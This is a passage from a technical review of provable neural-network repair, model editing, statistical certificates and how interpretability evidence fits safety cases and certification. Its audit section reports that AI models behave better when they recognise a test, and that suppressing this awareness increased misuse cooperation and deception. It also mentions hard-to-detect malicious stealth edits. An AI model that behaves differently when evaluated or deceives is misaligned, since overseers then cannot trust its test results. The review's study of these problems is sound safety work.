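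This is hard in an ordinary network because a weight affects both the value that reaches a ReLU and whether the ReLU is on. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore make two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on, and the other computes the values. If they change only one layer in the second copy, the output varies linearly with the change.

Their example network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The specification asks for outputs between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0. With $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ as changes to three weights, the repaired outputs are

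$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5\Delta_2$$

$$N'(1.5)=-1-1.5\Delta_2+1.5\Delta_3+\Delta_4$$

Linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints, can find the solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes. That solution is $\Delta_2=0.6$, $\Delta_3\approx1.13$ and $\Delta_4=0$, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

The same method can cover infinitely many inputs if the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Sotoudeh and Thakur divide the input set into pieces on which the output is linear. On each piece the output is most extreme at a corner, so if all the corners satisfy the specification, the whole piece does too. Finding the corners is practical for lines and planes, but not for regions with many dimensions.

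For images, they repaired SqueezeNet, a network with 727,626 parameters, on 752 misclassified pictures. Repair succeeded in seven of the ten layers, was provably impossible in two, and timed out in one. Repairing the best layer lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 to 15.4 for fine-tuning. The method minimises the change to the weights, which seems to limit side effects, but the proof does not bound how many other answers change.

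Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment on aircraft collision avoidance shows how much the guarantee depends on the chosen set of inputs. The network takes five numbers that describe an encounter and recommends a manoeuvre. It violated a safety property, so they repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space, and the property now holds everywhere on those slices. Of 5,466 other inputs that had violated the property, the repair corrected 5,176, but 290 still violated it.

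### From slices to whole regions

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a second copy of the network. The method describes each region by its corners, which limits it to simple shapes with few corners. A box in which all 784 pixels of a small image can vary has $2^{784}$ corners.

Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, avoid listing corners. Their method, PREPARED, writes the bounds on the output as linear constraints on the new weights. For example, if an input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ and the new weight is $w$, the product $xw$ can't exceed a number $v$ that satisfies

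$$v\ge lw,\qquad v\ge uw$$

whatever $w$ turns out to be. For a ReLU with input $x$, an upper bound $y$ needs only $y\ge x$ and $y\ge0$. A linear program then looks for the smallest change in the weights that keeps all the bounds within the specification. Because the method uses bounds, it may find no edit where one exists, but any edit it finds is correct for the entire region.

A 2022 verification competition included 423 cases in which a network violated a property. PREPARED successfully edited the network in all of them, taking at most 45 seconds for each, while the best alternative succeeded in 185. Tao and Thakur couldn't measure how the edits affected the networks' accuracy, because the benchmarks contain no data for that.

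They also edited image classifiers with 17.2 and 51.9 million parameters so that 50 foggy images each kept the right label under tiny changes to every pixel. The larger network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 28.9% to 28.2%. The edit also removed some existing guarantees, as the share of test images on which a verifier could prove the same robustness fell from 20.5% to 16.8%.

The experiment closest to language-model editing used a 12-layer version of BERT, a transformer, that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Tao and Thakur could include only sentences their verifier could process. There were 66 when the numbers representing a sentence could shift by up to 0.0001, and 26 when they could shift by up to 0.0005. PREPARED made the label provably stable for all of them, though 60 of the 66 and 24 of the 26 were already stable. Shifts this small almost certainly don't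 turn one word into another, so the proof doesn't cover even a mild paraphrase.

### Proofs about larger language models

*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by Tao and Thakur, edited two much larger models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. It proved a different kind of property, about integrated gradients, which estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. For up to 200 misclassified sentences, the edit brought these estimates within a fixed distance of those from a larger model that classified the sentences correctly. It succeeded for every sentence, and the edited models' accuracy either improved or fell by no more than about 2.3 points.

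The result shows that exact constraints are possible at this scale, but only for a finite list of inputs. Tao and Thakur also warn that someone could use the method to tamper with a model's explanations.

Among these studies, the models are smaller where the proofs cover more.

| What the proof covers | Largest model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A list of inputs | 1.7 billion parameters | 200 sentences |
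| Tiny boxes around listed inputs | 51.9 million parameters | 50 foggy images |
| Whole lines between two inputs | 88,010 parameters | A digit under every amount of fog |
| Planes through the input space | 13,350 parameters | Ten slices of aircraft encounters |

Some recent work targets text models directly. *WARP* (2026) attempts guaranteed repair of a transformer's inner layers, and calls ROME, MEMIT and MEND heuristic because they offer no formal guarantee of correctness. *FORGE* (2026) repairs models that generate toxic text. Before a repair is accepted, the model generates the whole sentence, always choosing the most likely token, and a toxicity classifier scores it. One version of the method also guarantees that a harmless token beats every toxic candidate by a set margin at the repaired positions, and that the most likely token stays the same at protected positions.

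These certificates cover the samples in the repair set. An operator could confirm most of what they prove by running the same prompts, so for these samples the proof adds little to testing. The proof also depends on the toxicity classifier being right. Proof is much more valuable when the set is too large to test.

A fixed steering vector adds a constant in one layer, so a verifier can treat the steered model like any other network. But the intended behaviour, such as admitting doubt when the answer is wrong, is harder to write as a condition on scores than a preference for 45 over 40. The steering direction may also be unavailable. Cirillo and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder isn't guaranteed to contain the concept an operator wants to suppress.

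### Editors that act only inside a region

Another way to seek a guarantee is to use a memory-based editor, which leaves the original weights unchanged and applies a correction only to prompts that seem to fall within the correction's scope.

GRACE stores the activation that the edit prompt produces at one layer, together with a radius and a replacement output. If a new prompt's activation lies within that radius of the stored one, the layer returns the replacement. Otherwise, it computes its usual output. SERAC, an editor from 2022, uses a trained classifier to compare each prompt with the stored edits. If the classifier predicts that an edit applies, a second, smaller model generates the answer. Otherwise, the original model does.

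When the trigger in GRACE or SERAC does not fire, the answer is exactly what the original model would have given. This holds for every such input, a guarantee that no ROME-type update can give. GRACE's guarantee is more exact because anyone can calculate whether an activation lies inside a stored ball. SERAC's boundary is learned by a classifier, so an operator knows that locality is exact outside the boundary but has no simple description of where it lies. Conditional steering also changes nothing while its switch is off.

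An exact boundary can still include the wrong inputs. Suppose GRACE stores the activation $(1,0)$ for the torque question. A paraphrase produces $(0.8,0.5)$, at a distance of 0.54, and a question about the bearing housing bolts produces $(0.9,0.2)$, at a distance of 0.22. Any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the bearing housing question, which the edit should not affect.

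This fits GRACE's results in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where it left unrelated answers intact but hardly ever gave the new ones. An editor that never acted would also have perfect locality. Just adding an instruction before the question sharply lowered GRACE's score, probably because the instruction moved many activations out of their balls.

A narrow trigger also helps attackers. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) investigates how to correct individual errors reversibly, with a theoretical guarantee that the model's other behaviour stays the same. It finds that all families of modern language models are vulnerable to highly targeted, hard-to-detect malicious edits of the same type.

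### Limiting drift over many edits

For editors that do change weights, *LyapLock* (2025) offers a bound on the damage from a long sequence of edits. It borrows a method from queueing theory. Let $\ell_t$ be the error on preserved knowledge at edit $t$, and let $D$ be the average error the operator will accept. The algorithm keeps a running debt

$$Z_{t+1}=\max(Z_t+\ell_t-D,\;0)$$

that starts at zero. The larger the debt, the more weight the next edit gives to preservation. Adding up these steps over $T$ edits gives

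$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\;\le\;D+\frac{Z_T}{T}$$

where $Z_T$ is the debt after the last edit. If the debt is 5 after 1,000 edits, for instance, the average error exceeds the limit by at most 0.005.

The inequality always holds, but it is useful only if the debt grows more slowly than the number of edits. Such proofs normally assume that the edits come independently from one distribution, that the errors are bounded, and that some way of editing can stay within the limit. The independence assumption is as doubtful here as in Ma and colleagues' proof about lifelong normalisation.

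The bound also applies to an average, so a single edit may do great harm if others do little. The error is measured on a layer's outputs for sampled keys, not on the model's answers. LyapLock reportedly stays stable for more than 10,000 edits, which is valuable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will still give the right torque value for the bearing housing.

### Statistical certificates

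Randomised smoothing gives up on bounding each layer. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model gives a certain answer with probability at least $p>0.5$, that answer provably remains the most common one for any change to the input of length less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 300 noisy copies all give the answer 45, $p$ is above 0.99 with 95% confidence. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is about 1.16. The proof works for a network of any depth, but the guarantee belongs to the majority vote, so the operator has to run the model hundreds of times for each answer.

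Text needs a different kind of noise, such as hiding words at random. Suppose each copy of a 20-word question shows only four words. Changing one word can affect at most a fifth of the copies. If the model answers 45 on 95% of copies, it will still answer 45 on at least 55% after any two words are changed, so the majority answer can't change.

For an edit, proving that the answer stays the same under small word changes can be the wrong goal. Replacing "cover bolts" with "housing bolts" changes only one word, but the correct answer becomes 40, so the certificate would prove that the model gets the new question wrong. Robustness to word changes is desirable only where the meaning stays the same, and the number of words changed doesn't show whether it does.

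Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The operator takes 300 questions with known answers and scores each correct answer, with higher scores for answers the model rates worse. The 286th-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold. This set contains the correct answer with at least 95% probability.

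This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but the new question must come from the same source as the 300. The 95% is an average over all questions, so if mechanics rarely ask about this torque, the set could miss the right value every time they do. A set that contains both 40 and 45 would count as a success but wouldn't tell the mechanic which is right. The operator should calibrate again after another edit.

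Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a limit on certificates of this kind. They construct two models that differ only in how they use one input feature, which is always zero in the certification data. The models therefore have identical accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage on that data. When the feature becomes nonzero in use, one model's accuracy falls.

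The paper presents this as a proof that such pairs of models exist. It doesn't claim that deployed models usually contain such a feature, though a planted trigger works this way. It concludes that detecting the difference in advance requires access to the model's internals, which follows for any measure that depends only on predictions for the certification data. The paper also counts certified robustness among these measures. That seems wrong, because a robustness proof can cover inputs where the feature is active and so distinguish the two models.

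### Can an explanation shorten a proof?

Understanding how a network works might let engineers prove more about it with less calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, give about 17 million inputs. Running the model on all of them is a valid but long proof of its accuracy.

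A shorter proof uses an explanation of the mechanism, for example that attention favours the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof must also bound how much everything outside the explanation could change the result. The researchers created 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that described the model more faithfully gave tighter bounds on accuracy. These results are direct evidence that interpretability can contribute to a guarantee.

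The main obstacle was compounding structureless errors, small leftover effects with no pattern that an explanation could capture. Suppose there are 400 of them, each able to change a score by up to 0.05. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, 20. These transformers were also tiny and their task has an exact definition, so the method is still far from proving that an edited fact in a large model is correct.

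*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying renormalisation to neural networks. Physicists use renormalisation to describe a system at a coarse scale while controlling the effect of the details they leave out. In a neural network, the aim would be to find coarse features that matter for a behaviour and bound the influence of all finer details.

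This is a research agenda with guarantees as its goal, so an assessor can't use it as evidence yet. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense, and they describe the desired outcome as "guarantees—or at least diagnostics". They also leave open what "scale" should mean in a language model. Candidates include the length of context and the strength of correlations between activations.

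### What counts as a question about the fact?

Even a perfect verifier would need a formal definition of the inputs to check. An engineer can exactly define a list of prompts, a box around a vector or a ball in activation space, but none of these corresponds to "every question about the cover bolts". A mechanic understands that description from its meaning, which no one has formally defined. Tao and Thakur acknowledge the same limitation in PREPARED, which needs a formal property as its input. They say that safety properties for chatbots may be impossible or difficult to define.

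They mention two lines of research that might help: simpler properties that stand in for the complex one, and specifications learned from data. A learned specification shifts the uncertainty to whether the specification itself is right. Suppose a classifier recognises 98% of mechanics' questions about the bolts, and a proof shows that the model answers 45 to everything the classifier accepts. The plant can then claim success on 98% of the questions, but that figure is statistical and depends on how the plant sampled them.

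#### Restricting what users can ask

One option is to restrict the inputs to a set that can be defined. If mechanics have to choose from menus of 200 pumps, 50 parts and two units, there are 20,000 possible prompts. The engineer can run every prompt after each edit and establish a claim about all of them without formal verification. A controlled language with fixed sentence patterns allows more freedom, but ten positions with 20 options each give about 10 trillion sentences, which is too many to test and, for a large model, beyond current verification methods.

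A structured interface can let the mechanic ask in free text and still protect the torque value. The language model translates the question into a database query, the mechanic confirms that the query names the right pump and bolts, and ordinary software looks up the torque. Engineers can verify the lookup by conventional means. The remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the question and the mechanic does not notice. This arrangement is probably the most practical for the pump, but its guarantee comes from looking up the torque instead of editing the model.

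Neither solution works well for steering, whose purpose is usually to change how the model behaves in open conversation.

#### Building models that are easier to check

Another reply is to design models so that information stays in known places. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, trained a small GPT-2 model with a penalty for attention that crosses the boundaries between blocks of related words. When the penalty was strong only in the last layers, the model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model (perplexity 7.87 versus 7.57).

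But that version also followed the blocks least of all the penalised models, scoring 0.194, compared with 0.509 for a uniform penalty and 0.119 for no penalty. Its good performance may therefore come from the penalty hardly enforcing the constraint. The experiment used one small model and one book, and it localised attention between words, not facts in weights. A proof could use a hard limit on which parts of a model can read a stored fact, but a training penalty doesn't impose such a limit.

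## How can interpretability evidence be used in an assurance case?

An assessor with test results, an edit record and some evidence about a model's internals still has to decide whether this is enough to justify using the system. Safety engineers give their reasons for such a decision in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Interpretability evidence can support parts of the argument, but how much it adds depends on the claim it is meant to support.

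### Building a safety case for the pump assistant

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is something the assessor can trust, such as a test report, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Safety engineers often also record doubts, which are reasons a claim could be false even if the evidence is correct.

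For the chemical plant, the main claim might be that the assistant causes mechanics to leave the pump's cover bolts at the wrong torque no more than once in 20 years on average. If mechanics ask 50 questions a year and the edited model gets at most 1% wrong, it gives a wrong answer about once every two years. If a second person checks each job against the printed manual and misses at most a tenth of the wrong values, about one wrong value gets through every 20 years. The engineer needs evidence for the model's error rate, for the checker's miss rate, and for how the edit and the steering vector affect the model's other answers.

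| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The edited model gives 45 newton metres on at least 99% of real questions about the bolts | 300 sampled questions, all answered correctly | Mechanics may start asking differently |
| The edit left the plant's other torque values alone | All 2,000 values compared before and after | The comparison used one wording for each |
| Steering makes the model admit doubt more often when it is wrong | Tests on questions it gets wrong and questions it gets right | Some inputs move the wrong way |
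| Steering works through the model's own representation of uncertainty | Ablation and comparison with control directions | Other directions may have the same effect |
| The second person catches at least 90% of wrong values | Trials with planted errors | People check less carefully once they trust the assistant |

The last claim matters as much as the first, because if the second person trusts the assistant and misses half of the wrong values, one wrong value gets through every four years.

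Only the claim about the model's representation of uncertainty rests on interpretability, and the calculation doesn't use that claim. The claim gives the engineer some reason to expect steering to work on questions she hasn't tested. If it is false, she loses that reason but still has her test results.

Lee and colleagues also explain why older safety cases fit AI badly. Engineers normally specify what a system will do before they build it, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities after training. A supplier may also update a model without telling the companies that use it. Such an update could remove the torque edit and would make the plant's tests outdated, so the plant's safety case has to specify an exact version that it can keep using.

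When there are no agreed right answers to test against, developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than what it replaces. The plant could set this baseline by measuring how often mechanics misread the printed manual. But Lee and colleagues point out that many such baselines never had to pass a formal assessment.

### What makes an explanation good enough?

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough for its intended use. A developer who follows it has to show that the interpretability method explains the right thing and is faithful to the model. The developer must also show that the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and place, in a format they understand.

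An interpretability method has to suit the claim it is used to support. Causal tracing, for example, hardly predicts which layer to edit, so an engineer shouldn't cite it as a reason to trust an edit.

Ward and Habli also warn that explanations can mislead people even when they closely match a model's outputs. An explanation may leave out causes or change when the input changes slightly, and several quite different explanations may match the outputs equally well. Steering provides better evidence about causes because it is an intervention with a measurable effect. But competing explanations remain a problem, since Braun found that vectors pointing in different directions could steer the same behaviour about equally well.

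Ward adds in *Interpretability requirements*, a short guide for the University of York, that developers mostly need to understand the whole model, while users need explanations of individual answers. A causal trace would not help a mechanic much, who would be best served by the manufacturer's bulletin that changed the torque. Nor would it help much after a leak, when an investigator would want the edit log, the model version and a record of whether steering was on.

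Ward and Habli's main example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. One turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and the other turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians reason in the same order, so they can check whether the map makes sense. Nobody has interpreted either network, but Ward and Habli count the system as transparent because its structure is the explanation, which makes the explanation faithful by definition.

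That is true only of the structure. If the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the map doesn't explain the second network's mistake. But the design helps clinicians catch errors in the map without any research into the networks' internals.

### Asking less of the model

If an engineer moves the torque value into a checked database, the mechanic provides a similar checkpoint by confirming each query before ordinary software looks up the value. To protect the rest of the reply, the plant can also have the model leave a gap for the number, which the software fills from the database. A monitor, also ordinary software, then searches the reply for any other torque value. If it finds one, the mechanic sees only the database record.

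Checking that the number is plausible would not be enough. A permitted range of 20 to 60 newton metres would catch a misplaced decimal point but would allow both 40 and 45. Even a monitor that compares every number with the database could miss a value written in words, or advice such as "your old setting is fine".

Since the torque no longer comes from the model, the model's errors do less harm and the plant can justify a low assurance level for it. Most of the assurance work then goes into the database, the lookup and the monitor, which engineers know how to verify. The argument requires evidence that the model can't alter the database or bypass the monitor. In aviation, EASA doesn't yet let applicants lower a machine-learning component's assurance level in this way.

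The edit can still reduce how often the monitor blocks a reply. Suppose the unedited model mentions the old torque in 20% of its replies, the edited model mentions it in 2%, and the monitor misses 1% of these mentions. The share of replies that show a mechanic the old value then falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. The engineer can't assume this improvement without testing, because an unusual wording might cause the edit to fail and the monitor to miss the old value. It is more certain that the assistant becomes more useful, because fewer of its replies are blocked. Putting the approved value in the prompt might reduce blocking just as well.

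Steering can make the model more likely to report that it found no record instead of guessing. Ordinary software should still enforce the rule that no torque value appears without a record.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to update this kind of safety case automatically. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record that contains the measured value, the test conditions and a hash of the file tested. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. After an edit, the model's hash would no longer match the one in the old records, so the engineer could tell that those results belong to another version. Steering leaves the model file unchanged, so the engineer would also need hashes of the steering vector, its settings and the serving software.

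In Zhao's example, a system that answers from retrieved documents counts as truthful only if its data are certified and recall in the top five search results is above 90%. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the model could still take the bearing housing's torque from one of the other results. Zhao also suggests a "conservative" rule that gives two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 a joint score of 0.6. If the pair succeeds only when both models do, the true figure could be as low as 0.4.

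### Steering in developers' own audits

Developers already use steering to check their safety tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use, so before release, Anthropic repeats some tests while suppressing the model's internal signs that it is being tested.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 using directions from sparse autoencoders and from pairs of statements that described a scenario as real or fictional. The steering reduced how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

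Anthropic (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, also reports that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (an operator's advance instructions to the model). Results on other evaluations changed little.

Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may help with misuse more often in real use than its tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also guard against misuse in real use. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same internal signals during real attempts at misuse. If they were about as strong as in tests, the second explanation would be more likely.

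Results for later models have varied. Suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing it reportedly increased deception more sharply than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor. The problem of test awareness also seems to be growing, as Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

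Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 shows where interpretability evidence belongs in a safety case. One of its numbered claims concerns the findings of the alignment assessment, and the next is that the model could not have undermined that assessment. The report places test awareness under the latter claim, because good results might reflect only the model recognizing that it was being tested.

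Steering answers this doubt only if it removes the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz adds that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. A model that behaves well under steering may therefore still be aware that it is being tested.

Steering may also become harder as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes attempts to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into calling a caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer, but larger ones became incoherent before they did. The experiment used the simplest kind of steering, and the post acknowledges that a known fact may be harder to override than a vague impression of being tested. The result is a good reason for auditors to check that their steering vector still works on each new model at a strength that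 leaves its answers coherent, though it doesn't establish a trend.

### Can a real prompt do what steering does?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, April 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces internal states that no prompt can produce. A model with a limited context length can receive only a finite number of prompts, so at a given layer they produce a finite set of activations, each a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Steering moves an activation away from its original point, and a prompt could produce the result only if the activation landed exactly on another point in that set.

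Suppose a layer's activation were a single number, and the possible prompts produced 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Adding 0.13 would give 0.33, 0.63 and 1.03, which no prompt produces. Adding exactly 0.3 would turn 0.2 into 0.5, but Mishra and colleagues prove that such matches have probability zero under their assumptions about how training sets the weights. The result covers the usual steering vectors, which are computed from differences between averages. Even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

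The proof doesn't show whether a prompt could come close enough to produce the same answer. It also doesn't cover quantised models, where rounding could make different activations equal, although the researchers saw the same pattern in one such model.

In experiments on three models with up to about a billion parameters, the steered activations were far from those of any candidate token. Choosing the nearest token at each position usually reconstructed the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour. But when the prompt included 32 or 64 examples of the steered behaviour, a model sometimes behaved similarly, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones. This result contradicts the paper's broader claim that no real prompt can produce the steered behaviour, and it shows that the same kind of behaviour can arise from different internal states.

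Misbehaviour under steering doesn't by itself show an auditor that users will encounter it. If a steered model behaves well in hundreds of randomly chosen scenarios, the auditor can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the steered model. To apply that limit to real use, the auditor has to assume that the steered model behaves as the unsteered model does in situations it classifies as real.

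Auditors can test that assumption by comparing the vector with control vectors that disturb the model equally without reducing its awareness of being tested. They can also make the scenarios more realistic to reduce that awareness without steering. If realistic scenarios and steering change the model's behaviour in the same way, the result is much more convincing.

### Could interpretability be the basis of certification?

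Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* that mechanistic interpretability should be the technical basis for private governance, which includes audits, certification, insurance and purchasing requirements. They want developers to design models to be inspectable from the start. Tamper-proof logs would link each decision to the circuits (groups of components) that produced it. Certifiers could repeat standard interventions on every new version, and insurers could assess how robust the safety-critical circuits are.

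Sengupta and colleagues' strongest point is that behavioural tests may not reveal when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. Models' growing awareness of being tested supports this. But current methods may not be good enough to supply the internal evidence needed. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, that existing methods don't scale to the largest models, and that auditors could be misled by "explanation theater", persuasive stories that fail under scrutiny.

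An insurer would also need evidence that circuit measurements predict failures. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio predicts the average effect of steering fairly well, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which steering will fail. A proposal for models built to be inspected is less useful for an ordinary model that has been edited.

Certification experts were more sceptical in 15 interviews conducted between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024). Most expected explanation methods to be helpful at most. Some thought the methods would hardly matter, because performance requirements would suffice or the methods were too unreliable. Others, especially those who had used them successfully, wanted them as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

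Two interviewees raised a problem that also applies to newer methods. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume that the evidence is correct. An honest manufacturer could submit a wrong explanation, such as a vector labelled "uncertainty" that makes the model hesitate over everything. Sengupta and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a certifier with access to the model can repeat an intervention. Repeating it confirms the effect but not the label. To check the label, the certifier also needs to test the model on questions where hesitation would be wrong.

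Another interviewee said that ordinary software testing assumes one input can stand for a whole class of similar inputs. Testers can't easily define such classes for a neural network. Interpretability could help if researchers proved that a model handles all questions of a certain kind through the same mechanism, because a few tests might then cover them all. Gross and colleagues' proofs about tiny transformers are a step towards this, but nobody has proved it for questions about a fact in a large language model.

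The interviews are weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability than about explanation methods in general. Much of the discussion was about older tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an answer. Some interviewees were hopeful about mechanistic methods. All the interviewees came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks.

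Several reviews support a middle position. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concluded that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient. Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including mechanistic evidence, empirical tests, formal methods and data from real use.

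This position fits the evidence best, but it doesn't settle how much weight an assessor should give to interpretability. An assessor can judge this by removing the interpretability evidence from a safety case and checking which claims are still supported. At the chemical plant, the calculation of one wrong torque in 20 years would not change. Anthropic's answer to the doubt about test awareness would lose much of its support, because ordinary tests can't easily replace the interpretability evidence.

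Certification could also proceed without interpretability. *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that works without full access to the model. An accredited laboratory would collect evidence about the model's original training, its adaptation to a task, its use, and its outputs, such as program code. An application can meet a requirement in different ways, so the laboratory would have alternative sequences of checks and would need to complete at least one.

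If the scheme can't collect the evidence for one check, it drops that check and searches for another complete sequence. For an edited model, a certifier would have to include essential checks, such as whether the model still gives the bearing housing's torque as 40, in every sequence so that no certificate could omit them. The scheme is a research proposal, and its developers have tested it on an application that assesses the security of cloud systems. Editing would probably count as adaptation, but Bena and colleagues discuss only fine-tuning and prompting under that heading.
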